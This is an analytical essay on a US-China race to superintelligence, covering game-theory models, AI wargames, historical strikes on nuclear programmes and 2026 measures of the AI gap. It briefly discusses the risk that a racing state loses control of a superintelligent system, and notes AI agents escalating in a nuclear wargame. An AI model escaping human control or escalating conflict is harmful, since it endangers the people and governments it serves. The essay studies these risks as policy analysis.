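If fear of a rival's decisive advantage makes racing more attractive, it might also make racing more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their case against an American race to superintelligence on this point in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Supporters of the race hold both beliefs, and Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who does should oppose it.

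The first danger is war. China or Russia would see an American project that could defeat its nuclear deterrent as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would do, which contradicts the belief that governments are well informed.
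- It keeps the project secret, which is probably impossible for something so large.
- Its rivals think they can win the race themselves, in which case an American victory is far from assured.

A rival that attacked would still have to fear American nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman reply that it might expect to keep a cyberattack or conventional strike limited, and might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. The MAIM debate gives reasons to doubt that a strike would stay limited, since American commanders could mistake an incoming conventional missile for a nuclear one.

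The second danger is losing control of the AI, because a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would then endanger the country that built it. The system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, since slower growth would let rivals keep up or intervene. In theory, very fast growth is also when control is hardest. A race adds pressure to finish before reliable controls exist. The third danger is domestic. Whoever controlled such a system could probably override the courts, the legislature and the voters, so a project meant to defend American democracy might end it.

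The argument is a good answer to anyone who describes superintelligence as unstoppable when discussing China and as manageable when discussing the United States. But it does not show how large the dangers are, and the choice between racing and restraint depends on their size. Suppose a government values dominating its rival at 100, being dominated at −100, and a world in which neither side builds superintelligence at 0. If it races alone, it will win unless the race ends in a war or a loss of control, which would be as bad as being dominated. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint only if the chance of such an outcome is above 50%.

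However, Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive and be secure. Such a government would gain less from dominance, and if it valued dominance at 20 instead of 100, a 17% chance of catastrophe would be enough to make restraint the better choice. Their conclusion therefore depends on governments' motives as well as on the technology, because a leader who wanted supremacy for its own sake could accept all their claims about the dangers and still race.

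### Why the kind of dilemma matters

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, where each state likes mutual restraint best and races only if it believes the other will. RAND's second case (c = 30) has the same structure.

| Rank | Prisoner's dilemma (c = 10) | Trust dilemma (c = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Race alone: 74 | Both hold back: 60 |
| Second | Both hold back: 60 | Race alone: 54 |
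| Third | Both race: 50 | Both race: 30 |
| Worst | Hold back alone: 26 | Hold back alone: 6 |

Only the first two rows change places, but their order determines what verification can do. In the trust dilemma, a country that is sure its rival is holding back has no reason to race. In RAND's model, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival is also holding back is above (0.5 − x)(A − B) ÷ c, which is 24 ÷ 30, or 80%. If a government begins with even odds, and inspectors would catch a racing rival nine times out of ten, a clean inspection raises its confidence to about 91%. That is above the 80% threshold, so verification is enough to keep the agreement going.

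If c is 10, the same formula gives a required confidence of 240%, which is impossible. A government with proof that its rival is holding back learns only that it could race alone. Inspections can still help if cheating carries a penalty. If the rival responds to early detection by racing too, the cheат gets 50 instead of 74, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught is above about 58%. This works only if the rival can catch up after discovering the cheating. RAND makes a similar point about repeated games, where a country cannot punish cheating that it does not detect.

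Martin and Kelly (2026) say in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the law and security site Just Security, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Restraint can't be rational in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but it is rational in a trust dilemma if each government has enough confidence in the other.

The two governments may also face different dilemmas. RAND cites evidence that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy and the United States more about building the most advanced models. Suppose China would therefore get 70 from coming second, while the other numbers stay as in the first table. China would hold back if it were sure that the United States would, because it would get 85 from mutual restraint and 84 from racing alone. But the United States would still race, so China would too.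 Inspections could not solve this problem, because the United States would first have to become more worried about the race or less worried about losing it.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. They say inspection regimes have succeeded under these conditions in the past. Their expectation looks doubtful now that the leading models are commercial products whose programming skills are also useful for AI research. If inspectors cannot tell civilian AI from a bid for superintelligence, governments may lack the confidence they need to cooperate, even in a trust dilemma.

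### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Modelers choose the payoffs in these models. Wargames instead rely on the decisions of human players, who may be frightened, loyal or mistaken. The longest series of wargames about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, which researchers began developing at Oxford and Cambridge in 2017 and 2018. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play.

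Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. In each turn, a team can take two actions that it makes up itself and also chooses which AI research to fund, and it may keep either secret. Teams have scores for soft power, military power and cyber power. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice, including whether the most advanced AI is safe when a team deploys it. The game's term for such AI is "radically transformative", a category that includes AGI.

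Most groups had eight to twelve players. Students, think tanks, AI companies and insurers took part, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone working, or training to work, on AI development or governance. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and eight entirely online.

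Conflict was common in the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few" of them, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, though they do not count how many games included an attack. This was often a cyberattack meant to halt or steal the research. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan mainly to gain computing power by seizing its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. In the games, losing Taiwan's chips usually slowed AI development without stopping it.

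Teams rarely agreed to slow AI development or to develop advanced AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not. Individual teams may still have been fairly likely to comply. If each of four teams independently had an 80% chance of complying, at least one would cheat in 59% of games. But one cheating team may be enough to ruin an agreement, and the teams that cheated were usually strong in AI research.

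Players also treated secret preparations as more threatening than open ones. A visible military build-up was often less destabilising than a build-up of cyber power, which teams could hide. This fits the trust dilemma, in which each side's choice depends on what it thinks the other is doing.

The designers finished the series more worried about war. They came to think that a state whose rival was about to succeed would feel justified in attacking unless it already had its independence guaranteed, and that a good outcome often requires such a guarantee. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided Western countries kept their autonomy, since they consider this far better than a catastrophe. They admit they do not know what would stop a winner from breaking its promise, which is the commitment problem from the bargaining model.

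### RAND's exercises and other recent games

In RAND's "Day After" AGI games, participants play the president's senior advisers in a crisis and consider what the United States should do. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, according to its page on the games. It runs the same scenario several times with different people, which shows how much the advice depends on who takes part.

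Predd and colleagues describe a scenario called Two Moonshots, which was run six times. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its own system has reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants therefore had to judge technical claims about a rival's programme and a company's system, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

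Participants' advice reflected what they feared most, as well as their beliefs about a first-mover advantage. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. In RAND's game model, the first-mover advantage is the gap between A and B, and the safety risk is part of c. The exercises suggest that well-informed people in the same government could disagree about which game they are playing.

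RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times. It opens with a massive cyberattack that the American government struggles to attribute. Participants in these exercises advise only the American president, so the exercises cannot show how a Chinese government would interpret the American response.

In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A game model with full information rules out this kind of mistake by assumption. A wargame can miss it too, if people who think alike play both governments. The designers of Intelligence Rising noticed that their players, mostly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese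 ones.

### What players' choices can show

Some of the results of Intelligence Rising come directly from its rules. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would take rapid progress seriously. They also set up the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, and this happened in most games. That result reflects the designers' beliefs about regulation and is not independent evidence for them.

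Victory conditions can also encourage attacks. If second place counts as losing, a team about to come second has nothing to lose, so it should attack even with only a 5% chance of success. A real government that came second might still keep its territory, wealth and nuclear weapons. If it considered this half as good as winning, and a failed attack would mean ruin, it should attack only with a better than even chance of success. Intelligence Rising also has outcomes in which every team loses, but these do little to deter a team that expects to lose anyway.

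Players also know that the session will end. Much of the fighting in Intelligence Rising happened in the final turns, sometimes in the last minutes, when no one would have to deal with the aftermath. The theory of repeated games predicts more cheating when players know the end is near. Real governments might also see the arrival of superintelligence as a final turn, and the games would then capture something important about their behavior, but most political leaders expect to face their rivals again.

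Choices that the rules leave open are better evidence. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to delay, and no team delayed for safety reasons. Many of the players knew the risks well and had argued for safety earlier in the game, which suggests that competitive pressure can overcome sincere concern, at least when the stakes are imaginary. The Chinese government and company teams also tended to act as one without being told to, although this may mainly reflect Western ideas of China.

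The way people record games limits what others can learn from them. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design it, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the study. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, so some of the patterns they describe rest on memory. They acknowledge these limits. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) lists similar problems in wargames generally, including the players' backgrounds, the judges' decisions and a bias towards action, since people who come to play a game want to do something. League and Dawson's own game put AI systems in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. AI players can easily repeat a crisis many times, but nobody yet knows why they escalate when they do, so they are a doubtful substitute for human leaders.

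A stronger method is to change one feature of a game and keep the rest the same. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, did this in 2023. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised trial in which experienced players took part in crisis games that differed in how advanced the rival's AI was. The difference had no observable effect on the strategies they chose. The games covered military uses of AI, which players may have seen as one more weapon, and a small trial can miss a moderate effect. But the result is a useful check on the assumption that a rival's better AI must make leaders more aggressive. A similar trial about superintelligence could give only some groups a guarantee of their country's independence, or reliable inspections, and compare how often the side that was behind attacked in each group.

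## Past attacks on rivals' weapons programmes

Governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival first, usually because the rival was trying to build nuclear weapons. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, says that a government considering such an attack should weigh how certain it is that the rival will otherwise attack, and how much better striking first would be than waiting. The political harm of striking first can outweigh the military advantage, as Israel judged in October 1973 when it decided not to strike Egypt first.

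### The Soviet bomb

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent people wanted it to act while its monopoly lasted. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a history written for the Pentagon, names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those whose reasoning pointed to a preventive war against Stalin. The idea never received serious consideration, partly because the diplomat George Kennan judged Stalin much less reckless than Hitler, but the history gives most weight to Americans' strong moral aversion to starting wars.

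The United States also had military reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. In mid-1948 it had only about 50 atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union, which did not yet have any, could have retaliated against American allies by overrunning much of western Europe with its army. China could similarly threaten Taiwan if the United States attacked Chinese data centres.

Calls for preventive war grew after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. NSC-68, an American policy review, considered the idea in April 1950 and rejected it, partly because a surprise atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. That August the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, proposed in a public speech a war to "compel cooperation for peace", and the Truman administration disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had said he could destroy the Soviet atomic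 sites in a week. By early 1955 President Eisenhower's official policy also rejected preventive war.

Moral and military considerations both favoured restraint, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. But the United States has since attacked Iraq and Iran partly over their weapons programmes, and neither could retaliate as the Soviet Union could. Moral aversion alone is therefore a weak guarantee against preventive attack.

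### China's bomb

The United States came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy and his top advisers considered both bombing and covert paramilitary operations, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research organisation that publishes declassified records. They also discussed preventive action with officials from Taiwan. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes a huge American intelligence effort to track the programme. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy was considering a military strike at that point.

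Other officials doubted that a Chinese bomb would change much. In a study of October 1963, the State Department recognised that a bomb would help China deter attacks on its territory, according to the National Security Archive. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes the department's case for leaving American policy unchanged. The department argued that the United States was so much stronger that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic imbalance, and that China would probably go on probing its borders and supporting revolutions as before. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, received the study favourably.

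In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the bomb used enriched uranium, so a raid aimed only at plutonium production would have left the source of its fuel intact. An attacker could make a similar mistake about AI by bombing the largest data centre when the rival's main advance was a better algorithm.

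The nearest precedent for an attack between two nuclear powers came in 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. China already had a hydrogen bomb but few ways to deliver it. The United States made its disapproval known, and the Soviet Union did not attack. It may have been bluffing to force China to negotiate. The threat helped to bring China back to border talks that autumn, but it also helped to raise the danger of accidental war, because China put its forces on high alert and moved its leaders out of Beijing.

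### The risk that Kennedy accepted over Cuba

The United States accepted a much greater risk in October 1962, when it discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States within minutes. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the missiles hardly changed the military balance, but President Kennedy believed that leaving them in place would badly damage American credibility. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even.

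Kennedy considered bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but the general who would have led the raid expected to destroy 90% of the known ones at best. There were about three dozen missiles, so three or four might have survived. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, which gave Khrushchev time to reconsider. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

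Kennedy took this risk over a shift in power that his defence secretary considered small. He also faced something like a deadline, because an attack would become more dangerous as more missiles became ready to fire. The Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which made an invasion far more dangerous than they realised. The blockade worked because the missiles were visible and Khrushchev could reverse the deployment by shipping them home. A government could not reverse its researchers' discovery of an algorithm in the same way.

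### Iraq, Syria and Stuxnet

The attacks that governments did carry out were against countries without nuclear weapons.

| Attack | Target's means of retaliation | What the target did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Air force and army, busy fighting Iran | No military response | Lasting for the reactor, disputed for the programme |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Missiles, chemical weapons, allied militia in Lebanon | No military response | Apparently permanent |
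| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | Missiles, allied militias, hackers | Probably later cyberattacks | Months, or two years at most |
| Iran, June 2025 | Missiles, drones, militias | Missiles at Israel and at a US base in Qatar | Enrichment apparently stopped |
| Iran, from February 2026 | The same, plus control over the Strait of Hormuz | Attacks across the Gulf and a blockade of the strait | Little clear addition |

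Israel's government feared that Iraq would use plutonium from the Osirak reactor to make a bomb and threaten Israel's existence. It bombed the reactor before Iraq could load the fuel, because a later attack might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, but it started a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. By 1991 the programme employed thousands of people, and Iraq may have been only a few years from a bomb. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Supporters of the raid argue that it denied Iraq an earlier route to plutonium. Critics reply that French technicians and international inspectors would have made Osirak hard to misuse, and that the raid pushed Iraq towards a programme that nobody was monitoring. The evidence for the larger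 secret programme is strong, but nobody can know what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

The raid on Syria succeeded more clearly. Israel asked the United States to destroy the reactor, which Syria was building with North Korean help. President George W. Bush declined, partly because American intelligence agencies had little confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme. Israel then bombed it and did not officially admit this for more than ten years. Its silence let the Syrian government deny that there had been a reactor, so Syria did not have to retaliate. Syria cleared the site and is not known to have built another reactor. But its programme depended on a foreign supplier and a single reactor, so it was far easier to stop than a great power's AI industry would be.

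Stuxnet was a computer program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It changed their speed while sending normal readings to the operators, who at first could not explain why the machines kept breaking. The attackers feared an Iranian bomb, and American officials also hoped that sabotage would dissuade Israel from an air strike. Iran replaced about a thousand centrifuges and kept accumulating enriched uranium. Stuxnet did not lead to war, though American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on US banks.

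### Iran since June 2025

The air campaign of June 2025 did much more damage than Stuxnet. Israel attacked on 13 June, saying Iran was close to being able to build a bomb, and the United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reports that the attacks destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the others. Iranian officials said afterwards that enrichment had stopped, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judges that the most highly enriched uranium probably survived.

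Because of the attacks, inspectors also lost most of their knowledge of the programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that just before the bombing Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% (weapons-grade is about 90%), of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. A year later the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Iran had suspended cooperation in July 2025, signed a new inspection agreement in September and cancelled it in November.

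Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a second, much larger war against Iran. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first strikes, and some of their stated aims went beyond the nuclear programme. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran’s nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) reported that the IAEA's assessment of the programme was almost the same after three months of war.

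By August, experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought the strikes had significantly slowed the programme but not eliminated it. Iran might still have enough uranium, stored in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, for up to ten bombs if enriched further. About 44 kg, a tenth of the stockpile, could be enough for one bomb.

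Iran seems to have responded more forcefully when more was at stake. In June 2025 it fired 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire took effect the next day. In 2026, with its government's survival in question, it attacked American allies across the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis. Several ceasefires have failed. By November the Pentagon put the military cost to the United States at $48.3 billion.

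The strikes have not made Iran more willing to compromise either. In July American intelligence agencies judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) describes later assessments that Iran had become more confident of its military strength and its leverage over the strait. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council over uranium traces at undeclared sites. International Business Times' *UN Watchdog Says Iran Is Not Cooperating With Investigation Into Uranium Traces* (2026) also mentions growing activity at a suspected nuclear site deep inside a mountain.

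Iran might have built a bomb by now if nobody had attacked it, so this evidence alone does not show that the campaign failed. But the attackers still cannot confirm how long they have delayed the programme, even though they control the air over a much weaker country.

### A statistical study of attacks

These famous cases might give a misleading picture of when governments attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, therefore collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They found few such cases. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that nuclear facilities or materials in such countries were targets.

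Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two countries had fought before, if the rival was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted substantial harm to their own interests when they saw a particular country's bomb as a serious threat.

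The estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8, so its direction is much clearer than its size. Another team reproduced this result from Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code.

None of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is the most important limit on applying this research to the AI debate. The finding that retaliation does not deter attackers therefore cannot simply be applied to the United States and China. The other findings are somewhat more useful, since the two countries fought in Korea and their interests diverge on Taiwan. China is also more autocratic than the United States, so the pattern fits an American attack on Chinese AI better than the Chinese attack that most scenarios describe.

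### An agreement to stay vulnerable

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the main precedent for rivals agreeing not to protect themselves. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Each side left nearly all its cities exposed so that the other could be sure of retaliating without building ever more missiles.

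The United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites to check compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and each agreed not to interfere with the other's. This worked because a defence covering a whole country needed huge radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites found a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989, and the treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. A treaty between enemies can therefore last for decades despite a serious violation, if cheating is slow and easy to see.

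Supporters of MAIM want both countries to leave their AI projects exposed to sabotage, much as giving up missile defence left cities exposed to nuclear attack. But exposed data centres would encourage an early attack, whereas exposed cities discouraged one. Countries also gave up relatively little by forgoing missile defence, since the available systems were expensive and worked poorly. AI companies, however, need good security to protect their customers and keep out thieves.

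### How far AI resembles a nuclear programme

Like AI, nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, but inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. AI has no equivalent of the 90% enrichment that marks weapons-grade uranium, so an attacker would find it harder to prove, even after the attack, that it had hit a weapons project.

The attack would also hurt more people outside the project. Natanz served Iran's nuclear programme, but a large data centre may run services for banks, hospitals and foreign companies. Their losses would give other countries a reason to oppose the attacker and make it harder for the victim's government to pretend nothing had happened, as Syria's did in 2007.

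The greatest technical difference between AI and nuclear programmes is probably that a trained model can be copied. Iran has to move its uranium physically, whereas a company can store copies of a model in several countries. Like the strikes on Iran, an attack on data centres could destroy much of the capacity to make more while leaving the most valuable product intact. With less computing power, the owner could run fewer copies of the surviving model, but would not have to train it again.

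The delay also depends on how fast the target can replace its computing power. If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack does not change that rate, destroying half of the stock sets the country back one year and destroying three-quarters sets it back two. A five-year delay would require destroying about 97%. Bombing chip factories as well would lengthen the delay, but many of the factories that supply American AI are in Taiwan.

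The main limit of the analogy is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. There are some precedents for attacking a nuclear-armed country's strategic facilities. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Neither attack brought nuclear retaliation, which is evidence against the view that any such strike would lead straight to nuclear war. But both attackers were already at war with their targets, so they had less to lose than a country at peace.

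### Covert and open attack

The precedents for covert attack are more encouraging for an attacker. Stuxnet damaged a closely guarded programme without starting a war, and American press reports in 2017 described similar efforts to make North Korean missile tests fail. North Korea, which already had nuclear weapons, did not retaliate militarily, but it tested its first intercontinental missile that July, so any delay was short. A short delay might matter more in AI, where a few months could decide which country automates AI research first. Some successful sabotage has probably never become public, so the known cases may understate how often it happens and how well it works.

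Open attacks in peacetime have a much worse record. They caused a long delay in a country with one reactor and a foreign supplier, but Iraq and Iran both moved work out of inspectors' sight. The attackers struck Iran again within nine months, and a repeat attack would be far more dangerous against a nuclear power. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered open attacks on a great power's nuclear programme, but neither carried one out.

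An open attack on a rival's AI programme is more likely in a war that has begun for another reason, such as one over Taiwan. Many past attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars already under way for other reasons, including Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iraqi strikes on Iran's Bushehr reactors in the 1980s.

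## Conditions today: the gap, visibility and exposure to attack

No state has openly attacked a great power's weapons programme except during a war, so a government would need unusually strong reasons to attack a great power's AI. According to theories of preventive war, it has such reasons if its rival holds a large and growing lead, it expects the rival to use that lead against it, and an attack could work with consequences it could bear. There is a fair amount of evidence from the second half of 2026 about the lead, but much less about what either government expects.

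### How far China trails

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 65, while the best Chinese score was 47, for a model released that month (Artificial Analysis, *MiniMax-M4*). The gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in about six weeks.

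In January the gap was only four points, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Much of the growth since then comes from a change in the tests. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of the score depends on questions or answers that developers cannot see. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind on the new version, whereas the equivalent gap on the old one was three. Developers may have trained their models towards the public tests, or Chinese models may simply do badly on the new tasks. On a test of scientific research tasks, for example, Kimi scored 34% and the best American model 63%, but Kimi beat every American model on a separate test of work in a computer terminal.

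Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at a record low of about 3% on 9 October. On Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers, the best Chinese model was rated 1488 in November and the leader 1527, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). On the usual rating scale, that difference means users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. IT之家 points out that the votes measure preference, not ability.

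An official in Beijing who read China Daily in October would have thought China was catching up, while an official in Washington who read the new index three weeks later would have thought the opposite. Bargaining models predict a higher risk of conflict when two governments disagree about their relative strength, and these two could disagree even if they relied only on published figures.

Estimates of the gap in months have varied less. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the start of 2026, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In late November *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months.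 At the same time, Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, described the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months.

But a seven-month lag can now represent a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capability index since models that reason step by step appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without such reasoning. A seven-month lag equals about 3.5 points at the slower rate and eight at the faster one.

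The estimates in months are also less exact than they look, because companies release models at irregular intervals. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to handle this, which can give very different estimates. Suppose the best American model scored 108 in April and 120 in October, and a Chinese model scores 110 in December. The Chinese model is eight months behind if compared with the American model just below it, and two months behind if compared with the one just above it. The gap is seven months if American progress followed a straight line between the two releases. scaling01 prefers fitting a smooth line, which at least does not depend on a single release date.

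One release can also greatly change a company's position. MiniMax's December model scored 47 on an index where its previous model had scored 19, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). If an American planner had dismissed the company in the autumn, that judgment would have been wrong by winter.

### What unreleased models hide

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. If American companies kept their best model private for four months and Chinese companies kept theirs for one, a measured gap of eight months would mean a true gap of 11. With the delays reversed, the true gap would be five. Nobody outside the companies knows the delays, which probably vary from model to model. In *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, 有机大橘子 (2026) repeats a rumour that several Chinese developers have put off their next releases until January, so the December figures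 may understate what China already has.

Secrecy in the United States probably matters more than secrecy in China, because American companies are ahead. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo warned that American laboratories were moving towards closed development, which would make it harder for other governments to tell how close anyone was to AGI. He thought this uncertainty could itself lead a government to consider attacking data centres.

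Withholding models could also slow China down. Chinese developers have trained their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and they can't do this with a model that nobody outside the company that built it can use. The longer American companies hold back their best models, the larger the true gap may become and the harder it is for Beijing to see.

### The gap in chips

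China is much further behind in computing power than in models. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei's output will fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to perhaps 1% in 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory chips. According to Epoch AI, five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone has about a quarter.

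Chinese developers can use more chips than Huawei makes, since they have also relied on smuggled Nvidia chips and on chips rented in data centres abroad. According to Parekh, Washington and the American laboratories moved in November 2026 to block both sources, along with distillation. Money is another constraint. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

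Chinese models are not years behind American ones, as they would be if computing power decided everything. 有机大橘子 reports Anthropic as saying that people overestimate how much computing power a frontier model needs, and that it trained most of its Claude models in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40% of that in training. At that rate, a large Chinese company could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months with 30,000 H100s.

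The chip shortage now puts China months behind, but the delay could grow much longer if AI research became mostly automated, because a laboratory would then need chips to run thousands of AI researchers and their experiments as well as to train the next model. American models already do more for the same money. Huxiu (虎嗅网) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per test task, while MiniMax-M4 scores 47 at $1.74.

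Anthropic wants to use this advantage. In an essay about 2028, it argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they close the loopholes in export controls and stop distillation. It adds that such a lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. In the bargaining models, however, a lead that one side deliberately makes permanent gives the other side a reason to act early.

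### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A lead of nine months would be much more alarming if the leader's research were accelerating. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually good results of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. But in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

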